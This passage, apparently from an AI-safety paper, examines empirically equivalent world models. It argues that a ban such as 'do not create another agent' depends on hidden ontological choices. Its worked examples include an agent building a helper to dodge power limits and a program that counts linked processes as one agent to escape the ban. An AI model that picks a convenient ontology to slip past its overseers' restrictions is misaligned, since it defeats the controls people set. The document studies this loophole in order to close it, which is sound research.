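# Empirically equivalent world models and the motivated choice of ontology

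## World models, categories and forbidden acts

In computer science and decision theory, an agent is a system that chooses acts to reach a goal. To choose well, it needs a world model, which is an account of what exists around it and what would happen if it did one thing rather than another. Researchers use the term for anything from a video predictor to a full simulator. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) defines it broadly as a learned representation that captures aspects of an environment's structure, state or dynamics and so helps with understanding, prediction or decisions. A world model can be wrong, as in the *Math for AI safety* (2026) example of a pizza drone with a mislabelled map.

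Some AI agents carry an explicit model of their environment, while others only learn which act to take in which situation. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that even an agent of the second kind must have learned a predictive model of its environment if it does well enough on a sufficiently varied set of multi-step goals. It also gives an algorithm that extracts the model from the agent's choices. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their surroundings and to agents that act partly at random, though the extracted estimate of the model is worse for the random ones. Both proofs concern how the environment responds to acts. They don't cover how an agent groups its acts into kinds, and rules depend on that grouping.

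### Prediction and sorting

A world model does two jobs, and the first is prediction. In the standard set-up the world is in some state $s$ that the agent cannot see directly. The agent picks an act $a$, the world moves to a new state $s'$, and the agent receives a new observation $o'$. Write $h$ for everything the agent has seen and done so far. The model then has to supply the probability of each possible $o'$, given that history and an act. Where the number of states is finite, Zhu's equation for this comes to

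$$P(o'\mid h,a)=\sum_{e,\,s,\,s'}P(s,e\mid h,a)\;P(s'\mid s,a,e)\;P(o'\mid s',e)$$

Here $e$ is the environment the agent is in. The three factors on the right correspond to three steps: inferring the present state and environment from the history, working out where the act takes that state, and working out what the new state would look like to the agent. The sum runs over all the possibilities. The hidden states appear only inside the sum, so two models can have different terms inside it and still agree on every probability on the left. Zhu makes the related point that a learned model's internal representation need not match the true state one to one.

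The second job of a world model is to divide the world into things, give them properties and draw boundaries between them. Together, these things, properties and boundaries are the model's ontology. Dividing the world this way also sorts acts into classes, so that one transfer of money counts as a loan and another as a theft.

Most AI systems encode their ontology in numerical weights, where it is hard to read, but some agents write it down. *OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026) describes one built for ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. The agent keeps a plain-language description of the object types, properties and relations it has inferred, along with a Python program that predicts what each act will do. It checks the program against its record of past moves, treats every mismatch as a counterexample, and rewrites the program.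 The benchmark scores efficiency relative to humans. Using this system raised Claude Opus 4.8's score from 1.5% to 78.4% and GPT-5.5's from 0.5% to 84.3%.

Evidence does constrain the ontology here, but only through predictions. If the game is deterministic and the same act on the same type of object has different effects on different occasions, the types are missing a distinction, and the agent looks for one. If omitting a distinction never causes a failed prediction, the model passes the check whether or not it includes that distinction.

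### Why a restriction needs categories

A restriction is a rule that forbids an agent a class of acts or outcomes, no matter how much they would advance its goal. The prohibited category is the class the rule names, such as "harm" or "creating another agent". Bans on creating other agents are a current policy proposal. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from a series of international meetings of scientists, would bar AI systems from copying or improving themselves unless humans explicitly approve and help. The ban also covers "creating new AI systems of similar or greater abilities".

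A rule written only in terms of raw observations can miss what the designer cares about. If the rule forbids an agent to produce a given log entry, an agent that starts the process and suppresses the entry still complies. The designer cares about what the entry is evidence of, and has to use a category from some model to name it in the rule.

The point is easy to see in a formal proposal. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, designs goals for corrigible agents, meaning agents that have no incentive to resist when their developers correct them or shut them down. Such an agent is of little value if it can replace itself with one that does resist, so Hudson subtracts a penalty for creating agents of the wrong kind:

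$$R_P(s,a,s')=Q_G^{\pi^*}(s,a)-\delta_P\cdot\mathbb{I}(a\in\mathcal{A}_{NRC})$$

The first term is the value of act $a$ under the original goal. $\mathcal{A}_{NRC}$ is the set of acts that create agents without the desired property, and the indicator $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 for acts in that set and 0 for all others. Hudson makes $\delta_P$ larger than the full spread of the first term's possible values, so that no gain under the goal can outweigh it. But the indicator multiplies the penalty by zero for any act outside the set, so however large the penalty is, its effect depends on which acts the set includes. Hudson takes the set as known, says a comprehensive definition of which acts create new agents is "beyond the scope of this work", and suggests using acts that train a neural network on an incorrigible goal as a short-term approximation. That is a sensible stopgap, but it leaves out launching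 an incorrigible program that someone else has already trained.

There is a good reason for such a ban. *Low impact agency* (2023), a review of proposals for limiting an agent's effect on the world, points out that many of them cover only the agent's own states and actions. An agent told not to increase its own power can build a helper and let the helper gain the power instead. A rule against *losing* abilities does not have this gap. The trick works only if the helper counts as something other than the agent, since otherwise the limit covers the helper's acts too.

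### One agent or two

Suppose a program processes a company's data on one machine. Its operators forbid it to create another agent but let it start and stop processes, which it needs to do for its work. The program would finish sooner if it started a second process on another machine and the two shared memory and constantly exchanged intermediate results. Would starting the second process create another agent?

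On one model the answer is yes, because there are now two agents, which cooperate by sending each other messages. On another model there is still one agent, now spread over two machines, and the traffic on the link is internal to it. Both models make the same predictions about the next log line, the number of packets that will cross the link in the next minute, and what each machine will do if somebody pulls out the cable. Models are empirically equivalent if they agree on the probability of every observation the agent could make. These two are equivalent by construction, because they differ only in where they place the boundary of an agent. The evidence therefore does not settle which model to accept, a condition philosophers call underdetermination. Yet the ban covers the act only on the first model.

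If there is a fact about how many agents a system contains, experiments might find it. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would choose its acts differently if those acts had different effects, and gives algorithms for finding agents by experiment. It applies them to the actor-critic design, common in machine learning, in which one component picks acts and another scores them. When the model includes all the variables, it contains two agents, because the actor adjusts its acts to the critic's scores and the critic adjusts its scores to match the actual reward. A model with fewer variables contains one agent, and Kenton and colleagues call that description accurate too, though less detailed. The two models are not quite empirically equivalent, because the coarser one omits quantities that the finer one predicts.

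Kenton and colleagues' example of a human and a robot with a shared utility comes closer. They judge the causal graph correct, but the step that assigns decisions to agents gives every decision to a single agent. They call that result incorrect and hope to repair the method. This gap is awkward for the linked processes because the method miscounts the agents when the parties want the same thing, even with a correct causal description.

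Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, doubt that there is a frame-independent fact about agency. They say that an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal and adapts in pursuit of it, and that each of these depends on a prior choice, which they call arbitrary. They illustrate the choice of boundary with Niels Bohr's example of a stick in someone's hand, which may count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on the activity. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal proof to later work. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this turns agency into a property of the observer's perspective, and proposes looking instead for a class of information processing that only genuine agents can perform. Even if that is right, one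 must decide whether the two machines make up one system or two before applying the test.

Behavioural evidence can settle some classification questions. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) treats "this is a device" and "this is an agent" as rival hypotheses and uses Bayes' rule to weigh them by an object's movements in a toy grid world. This works because the two hypotheses predict different movements, and observing the object doesn't change the odds when their predictions are the same.

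The puzzle arises routinely in systems built on language models. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) discusses several candidates for the individual in such a system, including the model, the physical instance on a particular piece of hardware, and the conversation thread. One chip can serve many conversations at once, so these candidates give different counts. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine an assistant that starts seventeen copies of itself to speed up a home internet connection, and ask whether the result is one agent or eighteen. Their concern is legal liability, and for that purpose they would count each coherent set of goals as one agent. That makes sense for deterring wrongdoers, but it would be nearly useless for interpreting a ban on creating agents, because the more faithfully a copy shared its maker's goals, the less it would count as another agent. The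 red-line statement avoids this problem by explicitly naming copies.

A world model can also predict well without counting agents. The formal model in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) treats sub-agents as new physics processes that an agent can start with its actuators. In one example, an agent can build a car assembly line run by a sub-agent that obeys a stop signal or, for the same price, one run by a sub-agent that does not. The agent's incentives suppress the unstoppable version. This analysis does not depend on how many agents there are, and the model has no category to which a ban on "creating another agent" could apply.

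Under the one-agent model, the second process is part of the program, so every limit on the program's own power and conduct also applies to that process. To escape both kinds of rule, the program would have to count one agent when it applies the ban on creating agents and two when it applies the limits on itself.

### Goals that lose their object

The literature on AI has long recognised that goals, too, depend on a model's categories. An agent's goal may refer to states or objects in its ontology, and if the agent replaces that ontology with a better one, the goal may no longer be well defined. Peter de Blanc named this problem an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). His example is an agent taught classical physics whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum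 ontology, which may contain no reference to atoms, it is unclear what would satisfy the goal. The entry on the term at LessWrong, a discussion site, gives the human example of a believer who loses faith in God and must rebuild the motives that depended on it.

A smaller example from de Blanc shows the structure better. An agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. Its sensors detect only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five positions. Most people would say that it should still go to the right-hand end, but its old goal assigned values to four states and there are now five, so the values have to be translated to the new model (de Blanc proposes a mathematical way to do this). The agent can tell the two models apart by counting its steps from one end to the other. In an ontological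 crisis, the evidence has favoured a new model and the difficulty is restating the goal in terms of that model, whereas with the linked processes the evidence favours neither model.

De Blanc considers avoiding the problem by defining the goal purely in terms of what the agent perceives, since the set of possible perceptions stays the same when the ontology changes. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical design for a universal agent, does this by maximising the values in a reward channel. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because designers want changes in the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy for those changes, which the agent may seek to manipulate. The ban on log entries also relies on a proxy that the agent may seek to manipulate.

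The ontology identification problem is the problem a designer faces in pointing to the intended thing inside a model that the designer did not write. *Ontology identification problem*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, develops it through a machine that should make as much diamond as possible. The goal seems precise, since diamond is carbon in which each atom bonds covalently to four others. Suppose the machine is a version of AIXI with a webcam, and it considers every program below a certain length and running time as a hypothesis about its sense data. The designer can read off what each program predicts the webcam will send, but there is no general rule for finding diamonds inside the program. Even if the program contains an atomically detailed model of the world, the designer does not know the model's format.

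One could restrict the agent's hypotheses to universes of classical atoms, where diamonds can be counted directly. But the real universe is quantum, so according to the entry, the simplest hypothesis that still fits the data is a gigantic computer, made of classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the webcam. The agent would then try to make diamonds in the imagined universe outside the simulation, even though its predictions about the webcam could be flawless.

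If the agent does manage to redefine carbon in terms of protons, it must then decide whether carbon-14, with its two extra neutrons, counts. Arbital compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person once one thinks of minds as made of parts. Redefining a category in terms of smaller components requires deciding cases that nobody had considered, and some of those decisions are about values. Whether a linked process on a second machine counts as "another agent" is the same sort of question.

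Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, objected in the comments that the problem arises largely from writing definitions by hand into a fixed ontology. He argued that an agent that had learned from perception what a "programmer" is could relearn it the same way under new physics. This seems a strong reply for diamonds, since examples of diamond would still be examples of diamond under the new physics. It helps less with the linked processes, because any number of clear examples of separate agents would fit both models equally well.

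Neither problem requires the agent to have a motive for its choice of ontology. De Blanc's agent changes its ontology because it comes to believe that the new one is more accurate, and the diamond machine infers a strange outer universe because that is the simplest hypothesis left. In both cases, the goal ends up referring to nothing, or to the wrong thing, as a by-product. Arbital comes closest to discussing a motive in a list of things that future work should establish: that an agent has no incentive to influence how its objects of value are identified, and that it treats the boundaries of those categories as historical facts that its later decisions cannot change.

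The program with the linked process could have this incentive. It would finish its task sooner if it adopted the model that permits the second process, and no log entry will ever be evidence against that model. Can a program exploit such ties between models to serve its goal, in a way that differs from breaking a rule outright or misreading the evidence? What rule for handling ties would stop it?

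## How far evidence leaves the choice of model open

The one-agent and two-agent models of the linked processes agree about every experiment the program might run. To state this exactly, call any rule that picks the agent's next act from its history a policy. Models $M_1$ and $M_2$ are empirically equivalent if, under every policy $\pi$, they give the same probability to every history $h$ of acts and observations:

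$$P^{\pi}(h\mid M_1)=P^{\pi}(h\mid M_2)\quad\text{for all }\pi\text{ and all }h$$

The condition has to cover every policy because an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. If the program has never unplugged the cable, two models can fit its whole log equally well but predict different results from unplugging it. A single experiment could then distinguish them.

### The likelihood argument

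Bayes' rule gives the odds between two models after the agent has seen $h$:

$$\frac{P(M_1\mid h)}{P(M_2\mid h)}=\frac{P(M_1)}{P(M_2)}\times\frac{P^{\pi}(h\mid M_1)}{P^{\pi}(h\mid M_2)}$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. Its top and bottom are both long products. Each step contributes the probability that the policy picks the act, times the probability that the model gives to the observation that follows. The policy depends only on the history, so its factors are the same for both models and cancel, which leaves

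$$\prod_{t}\frac{P(o_t\mid h_{t-1},a_t,M_1)}{P(o_t\mid h_{t-1},a_t,M_2)}$$

For empirically equivalent models, every factor is 1. If the program initially assigns the two-agent model three times the probability of the one-agent model, it should still do so after a million log lines. Norton (2003), in *Must Evidence Underdetermine Theory?*, draws the same conclusion about hypotheses with the same observational consequences: the prior probabilities fix their relative probability, and no amount of observation can change it. The argument does not determine the prior. An agent with prior odds of a thousand to one strongly favors one model, and it needs some ground for this other than its observations, such as simplicity.

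Two models can also be hard to tell apart in practice without being equivalent. Suppose one model gives each log line a 51% probability of being a certain kind, independently of the others, while another gives it 50%, and the first is correct. Each line then adds about 0.0002 on average to the natural logarithm of the odds in favor of the first model. Multiplying the odds by 100 takes about 23,000 lines, because $\ln 100\approx 4.6$ and $4.6/0.0002\approx 23{,}000$. A job that ends after 500 lines leaves the odds roughly where they began.

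### Kinds of underdetermination

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* opens with the example of someone who spent $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. The total rules out six oranges but leaves open whether the person bought one orange and eight apples or two oranges and six apples. This underdetermination is temporary because looking in the bag would settle the question. Underdetermination is permanent if no possible evidence would settle the question, as with the linked processes.

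Philosophers also distinguish contrastive from holist underdetermination. In the contrastive kind, more than one theory fits the same body of evidence. Holist underdetermination arises when a prediction fails and the failure does not show which belief to give up. The French physicist Pierre Duhem described the holist kind in the early twentieth century. A hypothesis yields predictions only together with others, including assumptions about the instruments, so a failed prediction shows only that something in the group is wrong. When Newton's mechanics gave the wrong orbit for Uranus, astronomers kept the mechanics, proposed an eighth planet, and found Neptune in 1846. The same approach failed for Mercury, whose orbit they tried to explain with a planet, Vulcan, that does not exist.

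The program with the linked process could face both kinds of underdetermination. The number of agents is a contrastive question. A holist question arises if the program predicts 1,000 packets on the link and counts 1,200, because the fault may lie in its model of the second process, in the packet counter, or in its assumption that nothing else uses the link. The program could protect a favoured model by attributing every mismatch to the counter, but it can also test the counter separately, whereas no such test exists for the number of agents.

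W. V. O. Quine, the American philosopher who did most to spread the idea, extended Duhem's point from physics to all knowledge. He described beliefs as a web that touches experience only at the edges, and held that one can keep any belief, whatever the evidence, by changing enough of the others. Some sociologists of science inferred that social interests must settle the choices that evidence leaves open. Larry Laudan replied that Quine's defenders had shown only that people *can* hold on to any hypothesis, and that nobody had shown it would be rational to do so. According to the encyclopedia, this reply is too quick, because the principles of good reasoning that Laudan relies on are themselves part of Quine's web and open to revision.

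Norton calls the sociologists' inference the gap argument. Its first step is that evidence leaves a gap between data and theory, and its second is that a favourite social factor fills the gap. Norton attacks the first step, but he also points out that the second needs its own evidence in each case. Likewise, when models are tied on the evidence, an agent's goal could determine the choice between them, but showing that it did requires separate evidence.

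### How to build a rival

Anyone who claims that rivals exist should be able to produce some. Chen (2023), in *Laws of Physics*, gives three procedures for doing so. They rest on dividing any physical theory into an ontology and a set of laws for how the things in that ontology behave.

One way to construct a rival model is to move content from the ontology into the laws. The ontology of standard electrodynamics contains charged particles and an electromagnetic field, governed by Maxwell's equations and a force law. Chen's rival contains only the particles. It keeps the equations and adds an enormously complicated law that gives the value of the "field" at every place and time, but the "field" is now only a term in the rules for how particles move. Every experimental result is ultimately an arrangement of particles, such as the position of a pointer, so no result in the actual world contradicts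 the rival.

Another procedure changes only the laws. Einstein's equation permits many spacetimes, but one can propose replacing it with a law that permits only the actual one. The third procedure assumes the philosopher David Lewis's view that laws are just the best summary of everything that happens. Altering or extending the universe in a region that nobody ever observes may then change the best summary without changing the evidence.

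Chen counts two theories as empirically equivalent if both are compatible with all the evidence anyone will in fact gather. This is weaker than the definition above, and the difference matters to an agent deciding what to do. Chen's particle-only law records the field of the actual world. If an experimenter had moved a magnet the other way, the field would have been different, and the law gives no correct prediction for that case. To match standard electrodynamics under every policy, the added law would have to specify the field for each action the experimenter might take. The law that permits only the actual spacetime is even less useful, because an agent would have to know its whole future to write it down.

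With that repair, the first procedure works on the linked processes. The program could delete the second process from its list of things and add a rule that gives, for every message it might send, the probability of each possible reply. Its predictions would stay the same, but its model would now contain a regularity in the behaviour of a cable in place of the second process.

The philosopher André Kukla proposed simpler methods, algorithms that turn any theory *T* into a rival: "everything observable happens as *T* predicts, but *T* is false", or "the world follows *T* when observed and some other theory the rest of the time". Kyle Stanford, a philosopher of science, answers that such rivals only repeat Descartes's hypothesis of a demon who feeds people false experiences. He argues that they threaten all knowledge equally, so they reveal no special problem about scientific theories. Norton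 adds that they deny the structure that generates their predictions. He compares them to a geology in which the Earth came into being in 4004 BC with its fossils already in place. To decide which fossils should be in the ground, one has to work out the long history that the theory then denies.

### Quine's claim and its critics

Quine (1975), in *On empirically equivalent systems of the world*, argued for permanent contrastive underdetermination. As Norton quotes him, hypotheses imply what we should observe, but the observations do not imply the hypotheses, so there must be "alternative hypothetical substructures" that would surface in the same observable ways. Quine did not count every pair of empirically equivalent theories as rivals. Swapping the words "electron" and "molecule" throughout physics gives a text that looks absurd but makes the same predictions, and Quine regarded it as the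 same theory in different words. He took the same view of Poincaré's alternative geometries, in which one can keep almost any geometry of space by supposing a force that distorts every measuring rod.

Laudan and Jarrett Leplin objected in 1991 that equivalence does not last. What counts as observable changes as people invent instruments, and theories yield predictions only with the help of auxiliary assumptions, which also change. Evidence may therefore later distinguish two theories that look equivalent today. Norton's paper contains a good example, although he uses it for another purpose. David Bohm compared the probability of observing a difference between his version of quantum mechanics and the standard one to that of a kettle freezing on a fire. Norton remarks that one could once have said the same about distinguishing the kinetic theory of heat from a thermodynamics without molecules,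 and physicists did find experiments that distinguished them.

Defenders of underdetermination reply that a theory can always have *some* equivalent rival, even if the rival changes over time. They also say that we should compare whole systems of belief, including auxiliary assumptions. An agent's world model is such a system, at least for the agent's own observations. The objection still has force here, because the definition refers to observations the agent could make, and new sensors add to those. Any claim of equivalence is therefore relative to a set of sensors and possible acts. But a program in the middle of a job usually cannot wait for better sensors, and better sensors would not distinguish between the linked processes' models, which differ only in where an agent ends.

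Laudan and Leplin also argued that theories with the same consequences may differ in support, because one may follow from a more general theory that other observations support while the other does not. This fairly describes how scientists judge theories. But in the Bayesian calculation, the likelihoods of two complete world models already cover every observation, including those that support the more general theory, so this kind of support can enter only through the prior.

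Norton's own, more fundamental objection is that when a short article can prove that two theories have the same observational consequences, we cannot exclude that they are one theory in two notations. Such a proof needs a manageable description of those consequences, and normally the only one available uses the theories' own central terms. The proof therefore has to convert one theory's structure into the other's. Any structure that does not convert plays no part in the predictions, since the other theory makes the same predictions without it, and is probably superfluous. An example is Newton's mechanics with the universe at rest and the same mechanics with the universe drifting at constant speed. Physicists now discard absolute rest instead of arguing about it.

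Frost-Arnold and Magnus (2010) name this move in *The Identical Rivals Response to Underdetermination* and adapt an argument from Norton that it is presumptively always appropriate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* objects that there is no general guarantee that one can remove the surplus structure and keep what the theories share, and that calling them variants of a single theory requires strong assumptions about how scientific claims get their meaning. John Earman, a philosopher of physics, offers rivals that are harder to dismiss. General relativity permits universes with different overall shapes that no observer could tell apart, even one who lived forever, because light from the regions that differ would never reach the observer. Norton finds this example contrived and is unsure what the correct analysis is.

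The linked processes fit Norton's description almost perfectly. One sentence is enough to show that the models are equivalent, and each translates directly into the other. On Norton's view, there is probably no further fact about how many agents there are. That seems plausible, and it would satisfy a physicist but not the program's operators, because their ban contains the word that means something different in each notation.

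### Models nobody has thought of

Stanford thinks that theories nobody has yet conceived pose a more serious problem than exact equivalents do. Aristotle's mechanics gave way to Descartes's, then to Newton's, then to today's. At each stage, he argues, the evidence of the time also supported the later theory, which nobody had yet conceived. If this has happened repeatedly in nearly every field, then our present theories probably have unconceived rivals too. These rivals would not be equivalent to present theories, so future evidence could tell them apart. Each case of underdetermination would then be temporary, but new cases would keep arising.

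Many philosophers resist Stanford's argument. In response to the wider worry that evidence leaves the choice of theory open, Philip Kitcher says critics should first produce a rival, and then we can consider whether it is serious. Stanford grants that the historical record is fallible evidence. His argument is about fundamental scientific theories, which a program that moves data between machines rarely needs.

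Still, his point applies to any agent that holds a limited list of models. Bayes' rule divides belief among the models on the list, so it can favor one over another by a thousand to one even when both are wrong and a better model is missing. Most agents probably face this problem more often than exact equivalence, because they work from short histories, have time to consider only a handful of models, and have not tried most of the actions available to them. Running more experiments or searching for more models can help with this problem, but neither can decide between models that are exactly equivalent.

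### What training leaves open

Most AI systems acquire their models by training, so the choice of model is open to the extent that the training data don't settle it. Machine-learning researchers use the term predictive multiplicity for cases where several models score about equally well on a task but give different answers in individual cases. Two credit models, for example, might each be right about 80% of applicants but disagree about one in ten. A related fault, underspecification, occurs when the data and the test score don't determine which of many equally good models training will produce, so an accident such as the random starting point decides. Neither condition amounts to empirical equivalence. The credit models make different predictions about some applicants, and if one of those applicants gets a loan, whether they repay it will show which model was right.

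Fu, Liu and Tegmark (2025), in *Do Two AI Scientists Agree?*, observed this in a small setting. They trained networks to predict the motion of simple physical systems, and each network could build its theory from a library of 172 mathematical terms. For a mass on a spring, one term is enough (the acceleration is just minus the position). The network they examined instead used 42 significant weights, although many of the terms were nearly copies of one another. They then added harder systems in stages. From different random starts, one network failed at the pendulum, another managed the pendulum but failed at gravity, and a third failed only at relativity. Each had fitted its data until then, and those data gave no sign that its theory would fail on the next system.

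The same experiment includes a case closer to true empirical equivalence. Physicists can describe classical motion with a Hamiltonian, which here is kinetic plus potential energy, or with a Lagrangian, which in simple cases is kinetic minus potential energy, and both give the same motions. Fu and colleagues classified each network by whether its learned function combined the two energies with the same sign or with opposite signs. On the spring and the pendulum, more than 90% of networks learned the Hamiltonian form, but on harder systems most switched to the Lagrangian. Fu and colleagues conclude that AI scientists do agree, and they suggest that the Lagrangian description is the only one to survive. But the switch appears to have resulted from the format of the data and the design of the network, and to have little to do with nature. As Fu and colleagues explain, their data came as positions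 and velocities, which suit a Lagrangian directly, whereas a Hamiltonian needs a different choice of coordinates.

In some cases one can prove that the data leave a hidden variable open. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, consider a network that turns an input $x$ into an internal representation $h(x)$, a list of numbers, and then multiplies it by a matrix $W$ to get its output. Take any invertible matrix $V$, replace $h$ with $Vh$ and $W$ with $WV^{-1}$, and the output stays the same:

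$$(WV^{-1})(Vh(x))=Wh(x)$$

This holds for every input, so no amount of data about the task can show which $V$ the network has. The representation is hidden structure, a part of the model that its predictions do not determine.

The evidence does not settle $V$, so something else must. Shi and colleagues work out what settles it in a simple network that learns to reconstruct its own input. Under an idealised form of ordinary training, the network's random starting weights determine how far $V$ stretches the representation in different directions, and more data does not change this. Adding weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, makes the distances between representations the same on every run, so a routine engineering choice settles something the evidence leaves open. Several of the theorem's predictions failed when Shi and colleagues tested trained networks that did not meet its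 assumptions, so it is a guide to how training can select among equally supported models but not a law of deep learning.

How much this freedom matters depends on how the representation is used. If a straight boundary separates two categories in $h$, some straight boundary also separates them in $Vh$. But if the system classifies a new case by its nearest known example, stretching the space can change which example is nearest, and therefore which category the system assigns.

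### Do trained systems converge?

Neural networks might develop the same hidden structure even though accurate prediction does not require it. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis (Huh et al., 2024) holds that as networks grow more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, whether they learn from pictures or text. If the hypothesis is true, and the shared model includes the categories that matter, cases where different models fit the evidence equally well would be rarer in practice than the mathematics allows.

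The original evidence came from 1,024 captioned pictures. For each picture, the test finds the ten others that a vision model represents as most similar, does the same for the captions in a language model, and counts how many of the ten match. The overlap rose as the language models improved. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with far larger collections in *Back into Plato's Cave*, and the overlap fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. They explain that in a small collection two models may pick the same neighbour only because nothing closer is available. Given a picture of a car and millions of alternatives, the vision model finds cars in the same pose, while the language model finds captions about the same make. When they let the number of neighbours grow with the collection, agreement held steady. They conclude that the models share broad categories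 but organise the detail within each category differently.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found a different fault, which is that some similarity scores rise with network size even when the representations are unrelated. Wider networks score higher by chance, and deeper ones offer more pairs of layers from which to report the best match. Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairing of inputs to measure how large a score chance alone would produce. When they corrected for this, the apparent convergence of overall structure largely disappeared. The representations still matched in which items were neighbours, but not in the distances between them. They named this weaker claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

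The correction may have gone too far. Shi and colleagues show that correcting the best score over all layers can reverse a real trend, because the chance level can grow faster than the score. In one family of language models, the correction changed the trend with size from 0.68 to −0.85. When they fixed the layers in advance, the trend in overall similarity kept its sign, so they regard convergence of overall structure as an open question. They also attribute at least part of the fall that Koepke and colleagues report to the change of scale, since ten neighbours out of millions lie much closer than ten out of a thousand. This explanation does not contradict the finding about coarse and fine structure.

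*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) distinguishes shared relations from shared distances and tests for each, both among close neighbours and across the whole collection. According to Shi and colleagues, it found that relations converge at both scales. They doubt the large-scale result because its measure links all the items into a tree, and in the models they studied, about 88% of the links that two trees shared joined an item to its nearest neighbour.

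Much of the disagreement is about what "the same representation" means. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that nobody can assess the Platonic claim until its defenders specify what they mean by it. If any linear transformation between representations is allowed, agreement on a limited sample can become nearly trivial, but if all distances must match, networks of different designs will generally fail to agree. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the more basic doubt that some of the reported alignment may come from spurious correlations rather than a common reality.

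In *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) accept that representations align but propose a different cause. "Umwelt" is the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's word for the world as a given kind of animal perceives it. Bees, for example, see ultraviolet light but not red because of what they need from flowers. On this hypothesis, systems share representations where they face the same constraints, such as their senses, surroundings, possible actions and goals. Bosch, Sommers and colleagues attribute the agreement among vision models, language models and human brains to the fact that people took the photographs, wrote the text and chose the tasks. Some differences between systems would then be adaptations to different needs, whereas on the Platonic view they are errors that more data and capacity should remove.

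Bosch and colleagues cite systematic differences between species, between people, and between people and networks. Many image classifiers, for example, rely on texture where people rely on shape. These cases count against the claim that every capable system has already converged, but a defender of the Platonic view can say that present systems are not capable enough. Bosch and colleagues reply that a bee with more brain capacity and more data would still not acquire human representations. This prediction is untested. They propose training networks on data, designs and goals much further from human ones, to see where alignment with human representations stops.

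Even if the Platonic hypothesis were true, it would help less than it seems to with an agent under a restriction. The pressure to converge comes from the need to predict well and perform many tasks. Drawing the boundary of an agent around one machine or two affects no prediction, so that pressure favors neither choice. The evidence for agreement is also strongest for broad categories, while disputes about what a rule covers tend to arise over borderline cases. And if Bosch and colleagues are right that goals are among the constraints that shape a representation, two systems that receive the same data but have different goals may divide the world differently even before either has a prohibition to avoid.

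## When equally good models disagree about what is forbidden

Many choices between equally good models make no difference to what an agent may do. A physicist can describe a pendulum with a Hamiltonian or a Lagrangian, and a rule against letting it swing past ten degrees forbids the same pushes either way, because the angle is the same in both descriptions. With the linked processes, however, the ban applies or not depending on whether the model treats them as one agent or two.

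### The condition for disagreement

Write $P_M$ for the full set of a model's predictions: the probability that $M$ gives to every history under every policy. Let $C_M(h,a)$ be 1 if, according to $M$, act $a$ after history $h$ falls in the prohibited category, and 0 if it does not. Some categories depend on the model only through its predictions. For these, a single function $f$ satisfies

$$C_M(h,a)=f(h,a,P_M)\quad\text{for every model }M$$

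Empirically equivalent models have the same $P_M$, so $f$ gives the same value for each and they agree about every act. The pendulum rule is of this kind if a camera records the angle, because the rule then applies to any push likely to produce a recorded angle above ten degrees.

The converse also holds. If equivalent models always agree about a category, one can compute it from the predictions alone, by taking any model that makes those predictions and checking how it classifies the act. If two equivalent models disagree about even one act, the category depends on hidden structure. Logicians use the same kind of test, called Padoa's method, to show that one concept cannot be defined from others. They look for two interpretations that match on all the other concepts and differ on that one. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) note the connection to their own work on causes in *On Pearl's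 Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*.

Equally good models can disagree about what is forbidden when the answer depends on hidden structure, but not every pair can. For example, Newtonian mechanics with the universe at rest differs in hidden structure from Newtonian mechanics with the universe drifting, but both give the same count of agents on two machines.

### Two models of a treatment

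This medical example, small enough to check by hand, comes from Bareinboim and colleagues, with one variable relabelled. Let $X$ be 1 if a patient receives a treatment and 0 if not, and let $Y$ be 1 if the patient survives and 0 if not. Each patient also has an unobserved trait $U$, which is 1 or 0 with equal probability. In Model 1, $Y=U$, so the treatment has no effect. In Model 2, $Y=X\oplus U$, where $\oplus$ is "exclusive or", so the patient survives if exactly one of $X$ and $U$ is 1.

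| Trait | Model 1, untreated | Model 1, treated | Model 2, untreated | Model 2, treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $U=0$ | dies | dies | dies | lives |
| $U=1$ | lives | lives | lives | dies |

Each column contains one death and one survival, and the two rows are equally likely. Under both models, therefore, half of treated patients and half of untreated patients survive. A randomised trial of any size has the same expected result under either model. A cleverer schedule of treatments would not help tell the models apart, because each patient has an even chance of surviving whether or not they are treated.

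Now suppose a rule forbids an agent to kill anyone who would otherwise live. Write $Y_0$ for what happens to a patient without treatment and $Y_1$ for what happens with it. The treatment kills a patient in the sense of the rule if $Y_0=1$ and $Y_1=0$, and

$$P(Y_0=1,\;Y_1=0)=\begin{cases}0&\text{in Model 1}\\[2pt]\tfrac12&\text{in Model 2}\end{cases}$$

Under Model 1 the treatment is useless but safe, so the rule allows it. Under Model 2 it kills everyone who has the trait and saves everyone who lacks it, so the rule forbids it. If a particular patient took the treatment and died, Model 1 implies that she would certainly have died without it, while Model 2 implies that she would certainly have lived.

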